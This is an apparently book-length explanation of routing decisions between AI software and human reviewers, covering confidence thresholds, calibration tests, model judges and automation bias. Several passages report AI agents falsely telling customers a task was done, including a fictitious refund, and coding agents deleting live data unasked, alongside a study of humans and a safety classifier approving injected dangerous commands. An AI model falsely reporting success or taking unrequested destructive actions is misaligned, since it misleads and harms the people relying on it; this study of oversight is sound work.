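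One simulation tested how much extra human review improved results, using 900 pairs of thresholds and 10,000 cases, most with scores near 0 or 1. It measured results by F1, a figure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. When people reviewed 20% of the cases, the best F1 was about 0.93, and further reviews brought smaller and smaller gains. If the goal is the highest F1 rather than the most correct decisions, the range of scores sent for review should be centred below 0.5.

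Muric and Minton then applied the method to their own company's software for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. From the software's scores, they calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of the pairs going to people. This assumed that the scores were calibrated, and they had no correct answers to check the result against. They also assumed that reviewers made no mistakes. If reviewers caught fewer errors, but at the same rate for all cases, each review would help less but the order of cases would stay the same. If the rate varied, as with pipes and invoices, the order could change, and the cases nearest 0.5 might no longer be the best ones to review.

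#### Reviewers' time

An office may not have enough reviewers to do every review that would save more than it costs. If the reviewers have time for only 1,200 claims a month, they should take the 500 below 0.80 and then the 700 least certain claims in the middle band. The other 800 go through automatically. Lonkar sets the limit as either a maximum share of cases or a maximum number of reviewer hours. Hours are the better measure when some claims take five minutes and others an hour, because one slow review may take the time of several quick ones that would have prevented more damage.

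The limit matters most when claims arrive in bursts. If a storm doubles the month's claims, a threshold of 0.95 sends 4,000 of them to reviewers who can handle 2,000 properly. The office can let the queue grow, let the reviewers rush, or lower the threshold and accept more automatic errors. It should choose in advance, because otherwise the reviewers will probably rush. Research on learning to defer also deals with workload. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, cites a 2025 method for controlling how work is divided between experts.

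#### Errors in each group

An acceptable average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of claimants. Suppose that 400 of the 8,000 automatic claims come from people writing in a second language, and that the software gets 42 of these wrong (10.5%) and 38 of the other 7,600 wrong (0.5%). The error rate for the whole band is still 1%, but someone in the smaller group is 21 times as likely to get a wrong decision. If the office measured this group separately, it would send these claims to a person under the cost rule, because a review would prevent an average loss of 18.90 euros.

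Lonkar proves that one system can be better than another on average but worse on a critical measure, and therefore sets a separate limit for each kind of serious error, such as a wrong amount or a missing minus sign. An office could also set limits for groups of claimants. If no threshold keeps errors for every group below the limit without overloading the reviewers, then by Lonkar's standard the system is not fit to decide cases alone, and the office may not relax a limit after seeing the test results.

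Such ceilings are hard to verify for small groups. By Lonkar's formula, an office that wants to be 95% confident that a group's error rate is below 1% must check 299 independent claims and find no errors. For the second-language claimants, that is three quarters of the claims decided automatically in a month.

Sending more of one group's claims to human reviewers makes those claimants wait longer and exposes them to any prejudices the reviewers have. Still, *Predict Responsibly* (2017), one of the early papers on learning to defer, proposed deferral as a way to improve fairness as well as accuracy.

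### An experiment on where people do better

To set a threshold well, an office needs to know how often people are right at each score, but few offices measure this. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January and August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured it in a fact-checking experiment, used the results to design several ways of dividing the work, and tested them on new people.

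In this setup, an AI model gives each statement a score *x*, the calibrated probability that the statement is true. Software that acts on this score alone calls the statement true if *x* is above 0.5 and false otherwise. It is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the larger of the two numbers, which is 90% at a score of 0.9 or 0.1. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees the score classifies the statement correctly. Software should decide where max(*x*, 1 − *x*) exceeds *V*(*x*), and a person should decide elsewhere. This is the cost rule when reviews are free and all errors cost the same. It needs no separate catch rate because *V*(*x*) already reflects the errors that people fix and the ones they add.

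A perfectly rational person's accuracy would never fall below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), because they could copy the software when they had nothing to add. Automation can improve accuracy only because real people sometimes overrule the software when they shouldn't.

The method can be used without knowing why people make mistakes, but it assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they receive, and not on its wording or the information behind it. For example, a score of 0.7 must lead to the same accuracy as a message that the score is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. This assumption let the researchers use one measured curve to predict the results of designs they had not yet tried.

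#### Stage one: measuring the curve

In July 2024, 1,501 adults in the United States each judged 30 statements online. The statements came from a database of 41,969 claims based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of them true. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored the statements without internet access. For each statement, participants saw the AI's score and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability that the statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a 20-dollar prize. After each answer, they learned whether the statement was true.

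The participants were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The averages were close because two opposite effects offset each other. When the AI's score was 0.5, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the AI.

Participants also made less effort when the AI was sure, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5. But the main problem was overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. According to the researchers' later analysis, correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have added only 0.1.

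#### Stage two: testing the designs

The researchers used the curve to derive the best design with automation and the best one without it, then compared both with simpler alternatives. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five designs.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Stage-two accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides below 0.33 and above 0.69; people decide the rest and see the score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
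| Software decides up to 0.39 and from 0.68; people decide the rest without seeing each score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without seeing the score | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The 73.5% in the third row is the accuracy measured in stage one, which used the same design. The three signals in the fourth row worked like a traffic light, but participants saw them as the numbers 0.24, 0.57 and 0.81.

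Automating the high-confidence cases and showing people the score on the rest was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people decide everything with the score, and 1.6 points more accurate than full automation. Both differences were far too large to be plausibly due to chance. Hiding the individual scores after automation lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily have been chance. Showing people a traffic light worked as well as showing them the exact score.

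All five predictions fell within 1.6 points of the measured results, though two missed by more than sampling error would readily explain. People who saw the score on every statement did worse than in stage one, perhaps because they judged more statements and worked faster. People who never saw it did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. This violates the assumption behind the predictions, but the designs ranked almost exactly as expected.

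The automated designs were tested a little less thoroughly than they appear to have been. Participants never saw the statements handled automatically, so the researchers calculated the software's accuracy on these from its calibrated scores. That is reasonable when the scores have been checked against the true answers, as they had been here. In an office with unchecked scores, the same calculation would only reproduce the software's own estimate of its accuracy.

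Automation also reduced the average time people spent per statement, from about 45 seconds when they decided everything with the score to about 20 seconds under the best design. The second average includes statements that no person saw. The researchers counted only accuracy, so this saving is in addition to the improvement in the table.

### Why the score added so little

When people decided every case, seeing the AI's score raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Seeing the score barely helped once software handled the cases where the AI was confident, because the remaining scores fell between about 0.33 and 0.69. A reviewer can learn little from a score in that range except that the AI is unsure, whether the score is 0.45 or 0.60.

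The reason is the shape of *V*(*x*). When people see every score, their accuracy is the average of *V*(*x*) across those scores. When they know only the average score, their accuracy is *V* at that average. These two accuracies differ only if the curve bends. For the statements left to people in the second design, the average score was 0.57, where the predicted accuracy was 64%, and the curve was almost flat in this middle range. It bends a lot over the whole range from 0 to 1, which is why seeing the score helped when nothing was automated.

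A better way of combining people's judgments with the AI's would not have improved accuracy much either. The researchers built a statistical model that combined the AI's score and the participants' own probabilities using the best weighting it could find. It reached 75.3% accuracy, against 74.9% for the best design in the experiment. Setting separate thresholds for better and worse reviewers added at most about half a percentage point to any design's predicted accuracy.

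The thresholds can still affect how people judge the cases they receive. An appendix to the January version considers a design in which software may only confirm statements as true, and people decide the rest without seeing the scores. This resembles an office that approves payments automatically but leaves every refusal to a person. Participants would have been right 61.2% of the time on the remaining statements if they had judged them as they did in the full, unsorted mixture. Agarwal and colleagues predict 65.3%, because people who know that the statements most likely to be true have been removed will be more suspicious of the rest. They did not test this design, but the prediction is a reason to tell reviewers which cases the routing rule has already removed.

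### How far the result reaches

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the August 2026 revision shows how much the best design depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues combined the curve from their 2024 participants with the scores that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, achieved with web search.

| Result on 5,000 statements | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
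| Predicted accuracy if people decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Predicted accuracy of the best design | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people in the best design | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement slightly improved the results with the older model, but would make them 3.4 percentage points worse with the newer one. If only selected statements went to people, they would still decide roughly one in seven, but would raise overall accuracy by less than half a point. That is an average gain of at most about three points on the statements they review. At the claims office's prices, a review has to raise accuracy by at least 3.3 points to pay for itself, so the average review would no longer be worth its cost.

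These predicted figures assume that people would respond to a score from the new model just as they did to the same score from GPT-4o. People who knew that the software was usually right might defer to it more, or check less. Some of the new model's apparent errors also came from problems in the database. The researchers examined 20 of its disagreements with the official answers and found that 12 involved wrong or ambiguous labels.

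The reviewers were members of the public, and professionals may have different weaknesses. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and two other researchers. They also concluded that, unless doctors' mistakes in using the AI could be corrected, it was best to give each case either to a doctor or to the AI, and rarely to a doctor using the AI.

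Unlike the amateur fact-checkers, who overrated themselves, the radiologists knew roughly how good they were but distrusted the AI. In a model where an ideal reviewer with independent information gives a weight of 1 to both their own judgement and the AI's, the radiologists gave 0.87 to their own and 0.26 to the AI's. The fact-checkers gave 1.6 to their own and 0.8 to the AI's. Dividing the cases helped in both settings, but thresholds set for one would not suit the other.

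Claims reviewers also differ from both groups because they often read the same file as the software. In the fact-checking experiment, participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, and the two sets of judgements were only weakly correlated. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who shares evidence with an AI but treats its advice as independent confirmation. The AI's help can improve the person's decisions or make them worse, depending on how much evidence they share and how good the AI is. A reviewer who can telephone the claimant has something to add to an uncertain case, but one who only rereads the documents may not. The range of scores worth sending to the second reviewer could therefore be much narrower.

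The experiment also counted every error equally. At a score of 0.69, the software is wrong 31% of the time. Automating above that point made sense only because the participants were wrong even more often and mistakes about Wikipedia harmed nobody. The score is the point above which these reviewers stopped improving accuracy, and it does not show that the software is good enough to act alone there. If neither the software nor the person is good enough, an office needs better evidence or a better reviewer.

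Accuracy was also the only goal. On another measure, the best design reduced the average distance between the probability given and the truth by just 0.006, from 0.338 under full human review. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method can handle other goals, including ones that count reviewers' effort. They also accept that society may prefer people to make the final decision in some settings, including fact-checking. A more accurate division of work could leave people with either more or less control.

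An office that wants to use the method has to draw its own curve. It would give its reviewers a sample of claims from every band, under normal working conditions and with the scores visible, and establish the right answers independently. The top band is the hardest to measure. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 claims contains about three errors, too few to estimate what share the reviewers would catch.

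## Testing the confidence score that does the routing

With the threshold at 0.95, 80 of the claims office's errors each month take effect without review. These errors have high confidence scores, so they never reach a person, and hiring better reviewers or spending more time on each review wouldn't catch them.

The office also gets no warning if such errors become more common. Suppose an update makes the software wrong on 5% of the top band instead of 1%, while the scores stay the same. The reviewers still receive 2,000 claims and find the usual number of mistakes, but the unreviewed errors rise from 80 to 400 a month. To notice this, the office has to test the score against the right answers.

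### Calibration, ranking and stability

A test of the confidence score should measure ranking and stability as well as calibration. Ranking is good when wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. The score is stable if running the software again on the same case gives the same answer and the same score.

Suppose the software gets 900 of 1,000 claims right. The table shows two ways it might score them.

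| | Score on the 900 right proposals | Score on the 100 wrong proposals | Calibration | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat score | 0.90 | 0.90 | Perfect | None, because all claims tie |
| Timid score | 0.70 | 0.60 | Poor | Perfect |

The flat score is useless for routing because any threshold sends either every claim to a person or none. The timid score is far too low for the right proposals and far too high for the wrong ones, yet a threshold of 0.65 would send exactly the 100 wrong proposals to people. The office's threshold of 0.95 would send all 1,000.

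Researchers often measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy across bands of scores. They measure ranking by AUROC, the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The flat score has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, while the timid score has an ECE of 0.33 and an AUROC of 1.

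Calibration is the easier fault to repair. With enough labelled cases, the office could learn that claims scored 0.70 are right and those scored 0.60 are wrong, and adjust the scores to match. Adjusting the flat score wouldn't help, because claims with the same score would still share a score afterwards.

A score can pass both of these tests and still be unstable. Suppose 100 claims score 0.94 in one run and 0.96 in the next, while 100 similar claims do the opposite. The queue length and error rates stay the same, but whether a particular claimant gets a reviewer depends on the run. Stability doesn't show that answers are right, either, because software can misread the same policy clause the same way every time.

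### One cut-off, eight configurations

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how much routing depends on how an organisation sets up its model. Yorke used GPT-4o in eight configurations to sort 1,200 questions from UK Prime Minister's Questions, from 1997 to 2008, into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. The configurations differed in, for example, whether the prompt included worked examples, mentioned the historical period or asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

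Their accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, flagging any answer with a score below 0.99 for human review. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% (about 11 questions) to 41.0% (492).

| Configuration | Accuracy on all questions | Share flagged for review | Accuracy on unflagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
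| Default | 69.6% | 36.0% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 68.5% | 0.9% | 68.7% |

In the default configuration the score was informative, since these figures imply that about 55% of the flagged labels disagreed with the human coders, compared with 16% of the others. Still, 16% is a high disagreement rate for answers that all scored at least 0.99. With step-by-step reasoning, about 372 of the 378 disagreements would have gone through without review. An organisation that compared only accuracy would have seen little difference between the two configurations.

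The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one chosen point in its output, not a calibrated probability that the final label was right. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer. The score may therefore not have measured confidence in the answer at all, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. It still shows that a review rule can run without any technical fault and send almost no labels to people. Yorke didn't observe any reviewers, so we don't know how many of the flagged labels they would have corrected.

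If an organisation trusts only the labels on which different configurations agree, its reported accuracy can rise without any label changing. The eight configurations disagreed on 291 of the 1,199 questions with complete results. Dropping those questions raised the default configuration's reported accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%. It also removed half of the questions about public lands, so the higher figure describes an easier and different set of questions.

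On 191 of the remaining 908 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. The model may be right about some of these, because a question can fit several topics. For example, the coders filed a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three configurations chose social welfare. But all eight configurations use the same model, so their answers are not independent.

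Yorke also ran the default configuration five times with no changes. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels, and 65 questions changed label at least once. At the claims office, that would be 278 claims a month. Yorke ran these repeats about five months after the main experiment, under a model name that did not fix the exact version, so some of the differences between configurations may come from changes in the model over time.

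### Where a language model's score comes from

Developers can get a score from a language model in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same answer.

#### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Developers can use the probability of the tokens in an answer as the answer's confidence score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is the only confidence signal a model produces without anyone eliciting or interpreting it. However, this probability measures how likely the model was to write those words, which also depends on the text before them.

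Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect with five open models and four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149 and the AUROC was 0.568. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the average score was 0.732 and the AUROC was 0.757. Asking the models to put a probability on their answers instead gave an AUROC of 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text clearly reversed which method ranked answers better. A supplier's claim that one method beats another is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

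Many buyers can't use token probabilities. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) found that seven of the nine models they tested did not expose these probabilities. In the two that did, between 65% and 94% of cases scored above 0.99, which leaves little room to place a threshold. Rescaling spreads the scores out but keeps the cases in the same order.

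#### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Sun and colleagues tested this on three yes/no tasks and found that the stronger models ranked their answers well but used few distinct numbers. The median was six usable levels of confidence, and typically 58% of cases shared a single level. An office that wanted to automate 80% of its claims might be able to choose only 60% or 95%. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six tests.

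Taking confidence scores at face value can fail. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 judged answers and researchers accepted its verdicts when its confidence was at least 0.85, aiming for 85% agreement with people. On two of the four datasets, every run missed that target.

Confidence scores are harder to test for agents, because a score has to cover a whole task. Several next steps may be acceptable, so *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence as the probability that the task succeeds. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested estimates of this probability on 100 difficult coding tasks. After an agent proposed a code change, a second agent built on the same model inspected the change and estimated the chance that it worked.

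| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Rescaling the GPT estimates cut their ECE to 0.01, which is almost perfect calibration, but could not improve how they ranked the tasks. The rescaled estimates were close to the flat score in the example above. Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. It also raised the AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini, although with only 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance.

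Developers who have access to a model's internal activity can train a small program to predict failure from it. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, found that these predictions consistently beat scores based on output for three open models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a similar method on financial questions, with enough reviewers to check 20% of the answers. Routing by output-based scores sent reviewers 7–25% of the confidently wrong answers, while routing by internal signals sent them 26–40%, which still left most of those answers unreviewed.

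#### Agreement between runs

Another way to get a confidence score is to run the model repeatedly and measure the share of answers that match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Agreement correlated with correctness in every comparison, but weakly. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall, and only 52% of the time when at least 80% of its runs agreed.

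*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found a stronger signal in newer models. It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions and on altered versions of them, such as versions with the options reordered or the text translated. The results imply that answers with low agreement were wrong 34% of the time and answers with high agreement only 5.8%. But 89.7% of the answers had high agreement, so that group still contained 60% of the errors.

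Raising the required agreement from 80% to 100% would have removed only about 40 of these 1,213 errors. In 77.7% of them, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Using a second company's model would not have removed them all either, because the two models shared 159 of these errors on a common set of 4,264 items. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared about 45 errors of any kind.

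Confident errors might still be detectable if they are more fragile than confident correct answers. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested this on 532 yes/no factual questions, of which GPT-4.1 mini got 21.1% wrong with high confidence. Small disturbances to the input changed the internal states of three open models about as much on these questions as on the ones GPT-4.1 mini had confidently got right. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4.1 mini made the errors but the disturbances were tested on other models. Letting GPT-4.1 mini decline to answer worked better, cutting its confident errors to 2.8% of all questions, but it then answered only 42.7% of them.

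#### A separate judge

A second model can also judge the work and supply the score. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines customer-service agents that told customers a job was done when it wasn't. In one example, an agent announced a $686 refund that the database had no record of. Of 1,730 failed tasks, 616 ended with a false claim of success. Five judging models read the transcripts under several different instructions, and none reached an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the full task requirements. They tended to accept a confident closing message as proof that the job was done.

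Labelled examples mattered more than the size of the model. Small text classifiers that Advani trained on them did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on these tasks and 0.95 on a second set.

Checking what happened is better still. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the state of the software matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 finished computer tasks, while a language-model judge matched 95. A claims office could check the bank's record of a payment instead of asking a model whether the agent's report sounds right. Some questions, such as whether a refusal was fair, can't be checked against a record.

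A judging model from a different company may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 confident errors by one judging model on one set of cases. Three other models repeated the wrong answer in 33 of 36 verdicts, against about 18 expected if their errors had been independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this overlap in errors directly, and notes that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the first model did not use.

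Allowing an agent to retry gives a weak judge more chances to pass a wrong answer. Suppose a judge passes 10% of wrong answers and the agent gets up to ten attempts. If every attempt is wrong and the judge's mistakes are independent, a wrong answer will get through 65% of the time. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes the general point that allowing more attempts can raise the automation rate without guaranteeing better output.

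### Similar success rates, different amounts of review

The quality of the confidence score determines how much work people have to do. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this for 16 agents that audited patient records. Each agent audited 750 cases, answering questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and gave its confidence as a percentage. A finished audit was accepted if the confidence met a threshold and escalated to a clinician if it did not.

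If *c* is the share of cases accepted automatically, *a* the accuracy of those cases and *h* the reviewers' success rate on the rest, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

The researchers set a target of 76% and assumed that reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right. They chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target.

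| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate working alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Share of cases sent to people | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of accepted cases (calculated from *R*) | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability of the whole arrangement | 82.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases than the other agent and still ended up less reliable. The two were almost equally good at the job, but GPT-5.4's confidence was worse at separating good audits from bad ones. Across all 16 agents, accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with AUROC, which measures this separation, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

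Coarse scores were a problem here too. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the selection target sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked its audits better than MiniMax M3 and was equally accurate, but it needed almost twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold far exceeded the target. Comparing models at several targets is therefore fairer than comparing them at one.

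No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, and the assumed 90% accuracy may be too high for cases that were difficult for an agent. Sonnet 5 would still have passed if reviewers had got 67.7% of escalated cases right, while GPT-5.4 would have needed 80.5%.

### Testing a score before and after launch

The office can test its confidence score on the same sample of claims it needs for measuring its reviewers, provided that experienced staff work out the right answers without seeing the software's proposals. A supplier's benchmark can't replace this test, because the score may behave differently on the office's documents. Zhang and colleagues also recommend a small labelled test before relying on agreement between runs in a new field.

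The office should choose its threshold on one part of the sample and test it on the rest. The threshold that looks best on the first part usually does so partly by chance. Chatrath and colleagues allowed for this by aiming five percentage points above their target when choosing thresholds. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds then passed the second test, compared with 46% without the margin.

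The top band needs its own result because an average across all bands can hide a serious problem there. Suppose its scores average 0.99 but only 97% of its proposals are right. That adds just 0.016 to the ECE but means 240 unreviewed errors a month instead of 80. If the office checks 1,000 claims from this band and finds ten errors, it can be 95% confident that the band's error rate is below about 1.7%.

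The office should then break the results down by type of claim and group of claimant. In Yorke's experiment, overall accuracy was around 69%, but 440 of the 480 labels for questions about public lands differed from the human coders' labels. If the office found a type of claim with results that bad and scores still above 0.95, the routing rule would have to send all claims of that type to people, regardless of score.

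Any change to the model or prompt calls for a new test, even if accuracy stays the same, since Yorke's configurations had similar accuracy but very different review rates. Where the supplier allows it, the office should fix the exact model version so that the model can't change without the office noticing. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish these changes from a new reliability target or review cost, after which an office can recalculate the threshold from its existing results.

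The claims can change even if the software doesn't. This is called drift. Suppose the software is wrong on 5% of the hail claims in the top band and 0.9% of the others. If a bad season raises hail claims from 2% to 30% of the band, the band's error rate rises from about 1% to 2.1%, and about 170 errors a month take effect without anyone seeing them. This doesn't show in the scores, so the office also has to keep sampling decisions after launch.

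Some claims will be unlike anything in the test. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a calibration error, in one measurement, of 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these to 9.7 and 18.2, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice as large. A high score is therefore least trustworthy on the kinds of claim for which the office has no test results.

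*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists novel, high-impact and irreversible actions among those that still require human review. To identify the novel ones, the office needs a test that doesn't use the confidence score. It could send a person any claim that involves a new insurance product, a language missing from the test sample or a form the software has not processed before. A claim with no score should also go to a person. If the office started to insure home batteries, for example, people would decide every battery claim until the office had enough checked cases to test the score.

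## Making the person's review catch errors

A well-tested confidence score sends the doubtful claims to the claims office's reviewers, who then have to spot the errors. The office has assumed that they catch 60% of the errors when they read 2,000 claims a month. It can't take that figure for granted, because in one large test, people approving an AI agent's actions caught fewer than one in seven of the dangerous ones.

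### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published that test in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not that it concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if approved, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision.

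The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, although people are often kept in such systems to catch what the software misses. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to only 89.6%. People who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better than these testers, who also had to answer all the routine prompts.

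The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

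The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product. Its article doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap between 143 and 937 is too large to be chance, and the commands were supposed to be easy to recognise.

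Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they evidently object to some things, though they may reject a plan only because they wanted a different feature. The rules people write to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules to let shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

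Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an average session.

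### Why reviewers miss errors

Approving a command takes no special expertise in the agent's task, but automation bias also affects specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

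| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap comes from the help the right ones gave rather than the harm the wrong ones did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the system was simulated and was wrong on 30% of the later cases. The experiment is still strong evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead people who are good at the task.

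Language models can have the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 23 percentage points.

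Rare errors make this worse, because a reviewer who has approved dozens of harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to be different. The claims office's threshold helps because about one in six of the 2,000 claims it sends to reviewers contains an error, compared with one in a hundred of the claims above 0.95.

The effect of time pressure is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%, and time pressure did not increase that rate, though there may have been too few instances to detect an increase. When pathologists did follow wrong suggestions, they seemed to follow them more closely under time pressure.

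A reviewer may also lack the information needed to spot a mistake, as when the summary of Laura's claim gives the wrong length for the power cut. And approving is usually the easiest option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. The office creates the same problem if a claims reviewer can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse, especially if nobody tells the reviewer about wrong approvals.

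Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to change this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than the others. These results are self-reported, and the difference may arise because the heaviest users of agents both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

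### Green's objection to oversight rules

If trained specialists miss errors like these, a law that requires human oversight may not provide much protection. Green (2021) made this argument about government algorithms after reviewing 41 policies from around the world. Some of the policies limit decisions made by software alone, and others require that officials keep their discretion or that oversight be meaningful. Green's first objection is that people accept bad advice from algorithms and override good advice, so they can't provide the oversight these policies require.

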